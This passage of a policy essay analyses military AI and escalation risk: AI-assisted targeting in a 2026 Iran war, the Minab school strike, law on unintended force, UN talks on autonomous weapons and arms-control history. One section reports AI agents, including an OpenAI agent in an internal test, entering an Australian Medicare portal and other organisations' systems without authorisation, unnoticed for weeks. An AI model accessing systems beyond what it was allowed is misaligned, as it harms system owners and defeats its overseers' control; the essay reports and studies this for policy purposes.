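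Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) called it unclear that month how much the software contributed to any particular strike. CENTCOM's figure of 13,000, as Vision of Humanity gives it, is the number of targets struck, but Steven Feldstein later described it, in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, as the number of strikes conducted with AI assistance.

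Several experts believe AI made the pace of the strikes possible. Craig Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that without AI the strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out in the same way. Paul Scharre, quoted by Hvylya, said AI let the American military prepare sets of targets at machine speed.

They may well be right, but the strike figures alone do not prove it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to consider each one, because many teams work at once and planners can prepare targets long before a war. The average over the next 40 days was about 300 a day, so the first day's total may partly reflect work done in advance. People also decided how fast to go. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising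 targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

Israel's army worked closely with the Americans on choosing targets in Iran, according to Hvylya. Feldstein says Israel had already used AI targeting in its wars in Gaza and Lebanon, but that Iran was unique in its scale and in how openly the Americans used the technology. AI may have increased the number of targets Israel could attack in Gaza. But Israel's opponent there was Hamas, an armed group and not a state, so even a complete account of the software would reveal little about how states misread each other.

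The war with Iran may have changed how China sees American AI. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield, and cited AI-directed strikes in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Cooper, by contrast, had described software that helps people read data faster. If Chinese planners believe that machines directed the campaign, they may prepare for a more automated opponent than they face and automate more of their own forces.

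### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry puts the number of children killed at 123. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times.

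Investigators gave CENTCOM their findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the government had still not formally released any findings or directly accepted blame, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The public therefore knows about the inquiry mainly through leaks.

According to all the leaks, the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a military facility. The article also notes that the reporting does not establish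 that AI independently decided to attack a school.

Accounts of the software's role conflict. Bloomberg's sources said that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relates that, according to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and staff ignored them for "expediency". The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people.

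Both accounts could be true if they concern different staff or different software, but they point to different remedies. If officers assumed the data were sound because the software gave no warning, the army needs software that detects stale records and officers who know when it cannot. If officers saw the warnings and went ahead, better software would have made no difference, and they needed more time or a commander who would accept fewer targets. The first account describes an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not measure.

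Persi Paoli and colleagues warn about officers who act on a wrong classification. Minab fits that warning, whether or not AI made the classification there. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that AI adds speed and scale to the old problem of bad data. Suppose one target file in 1,000 is dangerously out of date. A campaign against 13,000 targets would then include about 13 such errors. If software halved the error rate but let the army strike four times as many targets, there would be about 26.

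The strike was a grave mistake, and a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to call it a war crime. But it is much harder to classify as accidental escalation between states, because American forces hit about 1,000 targets in Iran that day. Iran had ample reason to retaliate without the Minab strike, and the effect of that one strike is hard to separate from the rest. The same error could have had a much clearer effect in a single limited strike while both governments were still trying to avoid a war.

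### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was closer to the crises that worry strategists, because both countries have nuclear weapons. It lasted only days, and Perry World House (2026) notes that it escalated quickly to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan.

Both sides used drones, but a person can fly a drone by remote control and make every decision about its use. Governments can also order several rounds of airstrikes within a few days without AI, so the speed of the escalation is not evidence that AI was involved. Historians would need to know what targeting and air-defence software each side used, and what its officers saw on their screens, to say whether AI changed the pace or scope of the fighting or made either government misread the other.

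### Why the lack of a clear case proves little

None of these episodes shows an algorithm's error leading one state to escalate against another. The American and Chinese experts in The Straits Times' report treat such an escalation as a scenario to prepare for. In one version, a country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on its networks, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened.

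The absence of a clear case is only slightly reassuring, partly because of secrecy. Even at Minab, where the dead were children and journalists could study the site in satellite images, the Pentagon did not publish its findings for months. It would have stronger reasons to hide a fault in a system that watched for Chinese missiles. A government might also rather claim that it had ordered an attack than admit that it had lost control of a weapon.

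Crises between nuclear powers are also rare, and a few that passed without disaster could not rule out a risk that most governments would find intolerable. The same is true of the four serious NORAD alarms.

Even a full inquiry might not settle what caused the Minab school strike, which involved old data, unconnected databases, a rushed schedule, cuts in civilian-protection staff and possibly too much trust in software. If Iran had escalated in response, investigators would still have argued about whether to count that as escalation caused by AI.

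The recent wars are also a poor test of what theorists such as Altmann and Sauer fear most, which is two automated forces reacting to each other. Chatham House notes that both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets, but a drone that homes in on a lorry is not responding to another machine's fire. Heavy use of terminal guidance is therefore little evidence of what would happen if rival swarms met at sea.

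### An AI agent in an Australian government website

Civilian AI offers better-documented cases of software crossing a boundary without orders. In 2026 several companies admitted that their agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision) had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The National's *OpenAI admits governments among 'dozens' of entities that could be infiltrated* (2026) lists OpenAI's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google each got into three companies' systems.

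An OpenAI agent also entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent viewed unpublished material, including aggregate statistics and file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

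Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises documents later tabled in the Australian parliament, which show how the news travelled from the company to the prime minister. The dates are in Australian time; in US time, the breach happened on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
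| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement becomes public | 97 |

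OpenAI told Australia that its agent had breached a government health portal, so Australia did not have to work out who was responsible. Australia's own systems had missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why. OpenAI had also missed it at the time, and its staff found it later while reviewing billions of past runs. NDTV's *OpenAI Bots Access US Census Data, Company Alerts Dozens Of Organisations* describes this as a general problem, since the agents had acted largely without their developers knowing in real time.

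A hotline can help calm a crisis only if the person who answers knows what their own side's software has done. The experts in The Straits Times' report imagine leaders in Washington or Beijing having only minutes to decide whether the other government has attacked them. For up to 54 days after the Medicare breach, OpenAI could not have told Australia that its own agent was responsible, let alone that nobody had meant the agent to enter the portal.

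Once OpenAI knew about the breaches, slow procedures on both sides added to the delay. The company waited about a month, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". It then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and another nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI later apologised and acknowledged that it should have done more to notify Australia promptly.

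Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said the company would face legal consequences. His government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. He also raised the breach at the United Nations, where Australia had joined more than 20 other countries in calling for control of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

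On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* quotes him as saying companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The review's recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is weaker, saying that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound" reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that for now they could decide whether to notify anyone.

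This was an easy test. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered an intrusion into its health statistics. The two countries were not in a crisis, the agent did little direct damage, and the company came forward voluntarily. The dispute was between a government and a company, and it led to an apology and plans for a law.

Suppose instead that the agent had entered a Chinese military network during a confrontation over Taiwan. Beijing might well have assumed that an American company was acting for the Pentagon, especially since some AI companies do work for the Pentagon. An honest explanation would have sounded the same as a false one, and it might not have got through quickly. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023.

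An incident on a military command network might be detected sooner than one on a statistics website, because the network is monitored more closely and its owners would probably not leave a warning in a public inbox for a day and a half. But faster detection would only mean that leaders had to guess at the cause sooner. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that before Washington and Beijing could notify each other of serious incidents, each would need rules requiring its own companies to report them. Australia was still drafting such rules in November, after a breach of its own website.

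### Who can tell how autonomous a strike was?

OpenAI eventually traced its agent's actions by searching records it had kept. In a war, the army that fired the weapon usually holds the equivalent records and has little reason to share them. A video of a drone hitting a lorry looks the same whether a pilot or a computer steered the last kilometre. Anews, a Turkish outlet, says that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

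Official statements give little information about how closely officers review these systems' output or how well the systems perform. Cooper's assurance that humans always make the final decision would be true whether an officer spent an hour on each file or approved a long list in a few minutes. Armies that face questions about civilian deaths have a reason to emphasise the officer's role, while companies that want to sell software have a reason to emphasise the machine's. CSIS notes that government and industry partners now share more about Maven than ever, including video demonstrations, but a demonstration will probably show little about how the system performs in difficult conditions.

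Outsiders are also more likely to hear about some errors than others. The school at Minab had its own website and was active on social media, so reporters could quickly establish what it was. If Maven had presented an empty warehouse as a barracks, few people outside the army would have known. Errors that officers caught in time are even harder to count. Hart and Goldwater could report how many times NORAD's officers had conferred about doubtful signals, because the command had recorded the calls and Congress asked for the figures. Only the Pentagon can produce similar figures for Maven, which would include how many targets it suggested, how many its users rejected and how long they took over each.

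## What the law says about force that nobody intended

Under international humanitarian law, the legality of an attack depends largely on what its planners knew and checked beforehand. Two officers who hit the same school may be in different legal positions if one spent an hour on the target file and the other spent ten seconds. A separate body of law, based on the UN Charter, governs whether states may use force against each other. When a weapon fires by mistake, the law is much clearer about who owes compensation than about whether the state that was hit may respond with force.

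### Why commanders need to know what a weapon will do

The main duties are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify a target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol but accept these basic duties as customary law.

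An honest mistake does not necessarily break these rules. At Minab, much depends on whether staff could feasibly have checked the old file against newer images. If they ignored warnings to check it in order to move faster, as CNN's sources claimed, that would be hard to defend.

A commander cannot carry out these duties without some idea of what the weapon will do. Suppose he wants to attack a radar in a harbour with an autonomous weapon that might instead sink a ferry with 200 people aboard. If tests in similar harbours suggest that this would happen once in 1,000 attacks, the average toll is at most 0.2 deaths per attack, and he can weigh that against the value of the radar. If engineers tested the weapon only in a desert, the true rate in a harbour might be 1 in 10, for an average of up to 20 deaths, and he would not know it. The law requires him to weigh the risk to civilians against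 the value of the radar, though not with numbers, and the desert tests would give him no basis for doing so.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases much of its case on this problem. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. Users of naval mines do not know this either, so such ignorance does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. A commander can compensate by limiting the area, the time and the kinds of target. But the protocol prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, so using a weapon that nobody could confine in this way would already be illegal.

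Article 36 of the protocol is meant to identify such weapons early. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, stresses that these reviews are a legal obligation. But the article binds only the protocol's members, which review their own weapons and seldom publish the results.

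Software also makes it harder to know when a review is finished, because a targeting model, unlike a shell, may behave differently after every update. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a diplomatic meeting in September 2026, records that the American and French delegates both listed the review of modified systems as unfinished work.

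### Who is responsible when the boat sinks a ship

Suppose North and South are at peace. One of North's uncrewed boats, which is allowed to fire only at other uncrewed boats, mistakes South's patrol ship for one and sinks it, killing 20 sailors. North's president neither intended nor expected the attack.

Humanitarian law might not apply to unintended force, because it mostly governs armed conflicts. The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the Geneva Conventions does not count force as an armed conflict if a state used it by mistake and does not endorse it.

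North is still responsible for the sinking. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often apply although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for conduct that is its own and breaches one of its obligations. The sinking counts as North's conduct because its navy, an organ of the state, sent the boat out. North's intention matters only if the obligation it breached depends on intention.

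The ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter may be such an obligation. The legal scholar Olivier Corten argues that the ban does not cover mere mistakes, while others look mainly at the effects of an act. North would be responsible either way, because it also had a duty not to interfere with South's warship.

The commission's articles list six circumstances that can excuse a breach, and an honest mistake is not one of them. The nearest is *force majeure*, which might excuse a state whose military aircraft strays across a border in a storm. It does not excuse a state that knowingly took the risk, as North arguably did when it sent out armed boats without crews. In 2019 governments also agreed, in guiding principles on autonomous weapons, that accountability cannot pass to machines.

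North therefore owes South full reparation and must stop any continuing breach, perhaps by withdrawing the boats. South may pressure North by suspending some of its own obligations, such as tariff concessions, but the articles rule out using force for this purpose.

States have paid compensation for mistaken attacks. Iraq paid about $27 million for the sailors its aircraft killed on the USS *Stark*. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Both settlements took years to negotiate.

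Finding an individual to punish may be much harder, because most war crimes require intent or at least awareness of the risk. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate at the weapons talks defended the term "human control" partly because it helps establish who is legally responsible for a violation.

### May the victim strike back?

The law would have allowed the crew of South's ship to fire at the boat while it was attacking them, but it is much less clear on what South may do an hour later.

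Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks, and that a frontier incident is not enough. A burst of gunfire into the water ahead of a ship would almost certainly fall short. Sinking the ship might qualify, since the court later left open the possibility that mining a single warship could trigger the right of self-defence.

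It said so in *Oil Platforms* (2003), which is also the most relevant judgment on intent. In October 1987 a missile hit the American-flagged tanker *Sea Isle City* in Kuwaiti waters, and six months later a mine badly damaged an American frigate. The United States blamed Iran, which was then at war with Iraq, and attacked Iranian oil platforms after each incident. The court found that the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible. It added that whoever fired the missile, from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have aimed it at that particular tanker and had only programmed it to hit some target in the area. The court also found no proof that an earlier mine, which damaged the tanker *Bridgeton*, was laid with the specific intention of harming American ships.

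These remarks could help North, because operators also give an autonomous boat an area and a type of target rather than aiming it at a particular ship. If an armed attack requires intent to harm the victim state, a machine's mistake does not qualify, and South has no right of self-defence against North once the shooting has stopped.

That reading relies heavily on a short passage. The court had already found the evidence against Iran too weak, so it did not need to decide whether an unintended attack can count. William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, wrote in 2004 that the victim does not have to show that the attacker meant to harm it in particular. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts also thought intention was irrelevant and that only scale and effects mattered. Their view seems easier to apply, because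 South can count its dead at once but may not learn for months what North's software did.

Even if the sinking was an armed attack, South may use only force that is necessary and proportionate. In *Oil Platforms* the court called necessity a strict and objective test. If North has apologised and recalled its boats, South has little left to defend itself against. If the other 39 boats are still at sea with the same faulty software, South has a good case for disabling them, but not for bombing North's naval headquarters. If North admits a malfunction, that could therefore weaken South's case for retaliating against North but strengthen its case for destroying the boats.

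Governments also disagree about whether a state may use force in response to attacks too small to count as armed attacks. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. Judge Bruno Simma, in a separate opinion in *Oil Platforms*, accepted that a victim could answer smaller attacks with limited force. The commission's articles, however, exclude forcible countermeasures.

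This uncertainty is dangerous in a crisis. North's lawyers may tell the president that South has no right to retaliate over an accident, while South's lawyers tell their government that it does. North would then see a reply that South considers lawful as new aggression. North also has a legal as well as a political reason to blame the software for a shot the president ordered. The court could eventually decide who was right, but its judgment on the oil platforms came 15 years after the last attack.

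### A national rule against unintended engagements

The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its stated purpose is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the directive's definitions and requirements as current US policy.

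The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before deployment. A weapon should also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it should stop or request further instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, all systems must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term.

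If North had such a rule, firing on the patrol ship after mistaking it for an uncrewed boat would plainly be an unintended engagement. The earlier rescue case is harder to classify, because the commanders had approved the rule but would not have wanted that shot.

The directive has large gaps from the standpoint of stability. It does not require senior review for operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack, though these may have to return fire very quickly. The Congressional Research Service notes that it does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military version of the agent that entered the Medicare portal. The Pentagon can change the directive without asking any other government.

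### What the experts agreed in September

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on "elements" for a possible instrument.

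The elements describe lethal autonomous weapons by what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, distinguished an attack on a particular formation selected by personnel from an attack in which the system chooses targets within a category. On that reading, the Hornet could count as autonomous in some attacks but not others.

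The text also affirms that humanitarian law applies, requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance, and includes measures on testing and responsibility. But it lost much of the language most relevant to unpredictable weapons. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had praised the July draft for requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and for prohibiting systems whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped all four terms, and blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening it. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Brazil complained that the final version also did not recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit.

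Part of the idea remains. In den Bosch told the United Nations meeting that the measures are based on a requirement that the use and expected effects of such weapons "in different circumstances can be understood", but he did not say who must understand them.

Governments also disagree about the meaning of the non-binding text they agreed to. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that even the word "must" in the text only reflects obligations a state already has. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey also said that "control and human judgment" does not mean constant direct control of a weapon.

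### The vote and the review conference

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports 163 votes in favour and 9 abstentions, including those of China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

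In December 2024 the full General Assembly had passed a resolution on the same weapons by 166 votes to 3, as Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) records, and neither the United States nor Israel voted against it. The two votes are only roughly comparable, because the earlier resolution set up consultations and did not demand negotiations. Still, the United States, which has the most detailed national policy on such weapons, now votes against international talks on rules for them.

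The convention's members met in Geneva in November for the review conference they hold every five years. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating new rules. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the proposal failed and that governments agreed early on 21 November only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

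The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, according to Anews. It could be a binding protocol to the convention. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement, though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In September, Austria had warned that another round of deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes. The new mandate at least commits the experts to producing a text, but a single government can still block agreement on it.

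### The arguments for and against a treaty

The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules. This is fewer than the 163 votes, partly because a call for negotiations does not commit anyone to a binding result.

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law is too general. Austria fears that countries will each interpret it differently, and Turkey's statement gives some reason for that fear. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not pose a serious risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would allow all other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude objects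 whose military use may be temporary, such as a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon.

The United States replies that humanitarian law already applies and that a new treaty is unnecessary. Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, relaying a Newsweek report, summarises an American working paper of 4 November. In that paper, the United States argues that governments could adopt non-binding rules sooner than a treaty and update them more easily, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the states that ratified it. It adds that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

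The last point is a good argument against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but the ICRC does not propose one, and the point gives little reason to keep unpredictable weapons. Washington's proposal to spend five years working on its non-binding text weakens the claim about speed.

Russia told the United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Israel also opposes binding rules. China supports a binding instrument only once conditions are ripe, a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted by Excélsior, calls calculated ambiguity.

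Singapore made the most practical objection in September, saying that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building such weapons stayed outside it. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, but they cannot make the United States or Russia sign.

### Why a lawful weapon may still be dangerous

Many of the same limits support both legality and stability. If operators understand a weapon and it can attack only in a small area for an hour, it is less likely to hit a ferry or sink a rival's patrol ship. Checking a target also takes time, which may give a president a chance to stop the attack. The words that diplomats cut in September would have helped with both objectives.

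But humanitarian law mainly protects civilians and others who are not fighting. The ICRC's list of suitable targets includes missiles, radars and warships. Using autonomous weapons only against these would spare civilians, but in a conflict between nuclear powers it could direct attacks at the forces and sensors a government most fears losing. In Posen's scenario, NATO's attacks on Soviet radars and submarines could have been lawful and still have led Moscow to use nuclear weapons.

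A legal review also covers only one country's weapon at a time. A review in North might approve a swarm that returns fire at warships within a second, and a review in South might approve a similar one. Neither review would test what happens when the two swarms meet. The lawyers would ask whether North's commander can foresee the effects of his swarm, but South's admirals would still have to guess at those effects.

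The talks on autonomous weapons largely leave out decision-support software because it does not attack anything itself. SIPRI (2025) sets out three options for it: adding it to those talks, starting a separate process, or taking no specific approach. A rule on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the Minab strike if, as the leaks suggest, people chose the target from an old file.

One American proposal could serve both objectives. At the September meeting, the US delegation suggested, as a confidence-building measure, that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. South would learn much more if North said how close a ship may come before a boat fires, and how quickly North can order the boat to stop, than if North said only that its boats comply with the law.

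## What the record of agreements shows about controlling military AI

Governments could exchange information about their armed boats without a treaty, and some of the longest-lasting agreements were hardly more ambitious. The fourth of the 2020 objectives, efficacy, concerns whether states have enough incentive to adopt a control and keep to it once it becomes inconvenient. The best guide to this is which controls states have kept before, although most of those covered weapons that an inspector could see.

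### Which weapons states give up

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) examine cases from papal bans on the crossbow to nuclear treaties and argue that the success of arms control depends on its desirability and feasibility.

A state finds a control desirable if it thinks the weapon is more horrible than useful. "Horrible" here means that a weapon is cruel to soldiers, kills civilians indiscriminately or upsets the political or strategic order. A control is feasible if the rule is clear, states can obey it and check that others do, and only a few states have to agree. Usefulness tends to outweigh horror. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but most states have given up gas, while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs because nothing else gives them the same political power.

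The ban on blinding lasers is one of the successes. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed "to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", before armies relied on them. The ban is simple and has no exceptions for particular targets. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, because the ban depends on what a laser is designed to do, not on its power. It has held even though nobody inspects lasers to enforce it. But armies gave up little, since they had other ways to disable a soldier, so it is hard to know how much of their restraint is due to the ban.

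The rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships failed in both world wars. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine was supposed to surface, give a warning and take the crew aboard. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a submarine on the surface was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Governments restated the rules in the 1930s, but the main naval powers dropped them again in the Second World War. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

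The rule against submarines sinking merchant ships without warning failed because a submarine that obeyed it lost the concealment that made it worth having. Violations were easy to detect, since a sunken merchant ship was hard to hide. A rule that every drone must stay in contact with its pilot would have the same weakness, because armies buy terminal guidance so that drones can still hit their targets when the enemy has jammed the signal. A ban on autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons looks more like the ban on blinding lasers, since most leaders do not want such a system anyway.

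The test explains old cases better than it predicts new ones, because armies often learn what a weapon is worth only by using it. Lamberth and Scharre see this difficulty with AI, which many armies believe will transform war. That belief, true or not, makes them reluctant to give up any use of it.

They also find that the legal form of an agreement matters little. States broke binding treaties on poison gas but kept some informal understandings for decades. States comply mostly because they fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

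This makes a rule fragile if a state can break it by accident. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of August 1940, when German crews lost their way and bombed London. Until then, Britain and Germany had both been trying to spare cities. Autonomous weapons would add to the problem. Suppose North and South agree that neither side's boats will fire first, and North's 40 boats together make a dangerous mistake about once every 50 days, as in the earlier example. North would then break the agreement about seven times a year without deciding to. Such an agreement needs a procedure for dealing with accidental violations, or the first few will end it.

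### What an inspector would learn

Some agreements depend on inspection. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, describe a trade-off in which inspectors must see enough to be sure that the other side is complying, but what they see may also help their own side defeat it in a war.

The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia let inspectors visit a missile base and count the warheads on a missile, but the hosts could cover the warheads first. The inspectors learned how many there were without learning how they were built.

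A targeting model has no equivalent cover. To confirm that North's boats will not fire on crewed ships, South's engineers would have to test the classifier on many images of ships, and they might discover a paint pattern that makes it fail.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the trade-off can rule out an agreement that both sides want. Suppose a limit on autonomous fire is worth 5 to each side, and a side that cheats gains 6 if undetected and loses 14 if caught. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught is above 30 per cent. Suppose also that a complete inspection would catch every violation but expose weaknesses, a loss of 12 for the inspected side, and that a partial inspection would reduce both the chance of detection and the loss proportionally. With an inspection that catches 30 per cent of violations, each side loses 3.6 and still gains 1.4 from the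 agreement overall.

If an army can hide half of its violations by changing the software after the inspectors leave, inspections have to be twice as intrusive to deter cheating, which raises their cost to 7.2. Both sides are then better off without the agreement, although both would still prefer that everyone kept it.

### Why software is a hard case

Software makes this worse in three ways. First, it is dual-use. A program that recognises vehicles in drone footage may differ little from one that counts cars for a city council, so governments can't ban the underlying technology. Second, governments disagree about what "AI" includes, which makes it hard to write a simple rule like the ban on blinding lasers. Third, software can't be seen from outside and, as Altmann and Sauer warned, an army can change it within minutes of an inspection, whereas a new missile takes years to build.

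Lamberth and Scharre discuss several ways around these problems. Inspectors could install devices that report every change to a weapon's software. But an army might update its software just before a war for innocent reasons, and its rival could take the alert as a sign that an attack was coming. Engineers could instead build the permitted behaviour into a chip that nobody can reprogram, though a navy would hesitate to buy a boat whose faults it could never correct. Future techniques might let an inspector confirm how a program behaves without seeing the program, which would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off considerably.

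Governments could also regulate the visible features of weapons. If they fear swarms of small armed drones, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person flies. Cold War treaties took this approach when they banned whole classes of missile, including those without nuclear warheads. It works best for weapons that armies can do without. Ukraine and Russia would be very unlikely to accept such a ban now, because both rely heavily on cheap drones in their war.

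A limit on computer chips would be easier to enforce, because chips are physical objects and few countries can make the best ones. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips running for weeks. But a trained model takes far less computing power to run, and it can be copied or stolen. Lamberth and Scharre note that a freely available equivalent of GPT-3 appeared after 14 months. Chip limits could slow the development of the most capable language models, but they would do little about the simpler software in many weapons, because a program like the classifier on a patrol boat doesn't have to be large.

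The existing chip limits are American restrictions on exports to China, which Washington tightened again on 16 November 2026. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. The restrictions are meant to keep the United States ahead, but they also give China a reason to make its own chips. They are not arms control in Schelling's sense, because the two rivals have not agreed on them.

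Regulating conduct is the option that suits North's boats best. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous vessels should behave near other ships, including how an armed vessel should signal that it is about to use more force. South's captains could watch what the boats do, so South would not need to see the code. But an update could change that behaviour overnight, and the method would not work for AI inside nuclear command systems, where a rival can observe nothing.

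### Three Cold War agreements about accidents

As with military AI, the United States and the Soviet Union could not determine by inspection how human crews and nuclear warning systems would behave in the future. They reached three agreements within a decade that dealt with accidents and misunderstandings but did not limit weapons.

The first was the hotline agreement of June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. The two governments agreed to set up a direct link, keep it working and deliver any message promptly to the head of government. The link used teleprinters rather than telephones, so leaders had a written text and translators had time to translate it accurately.

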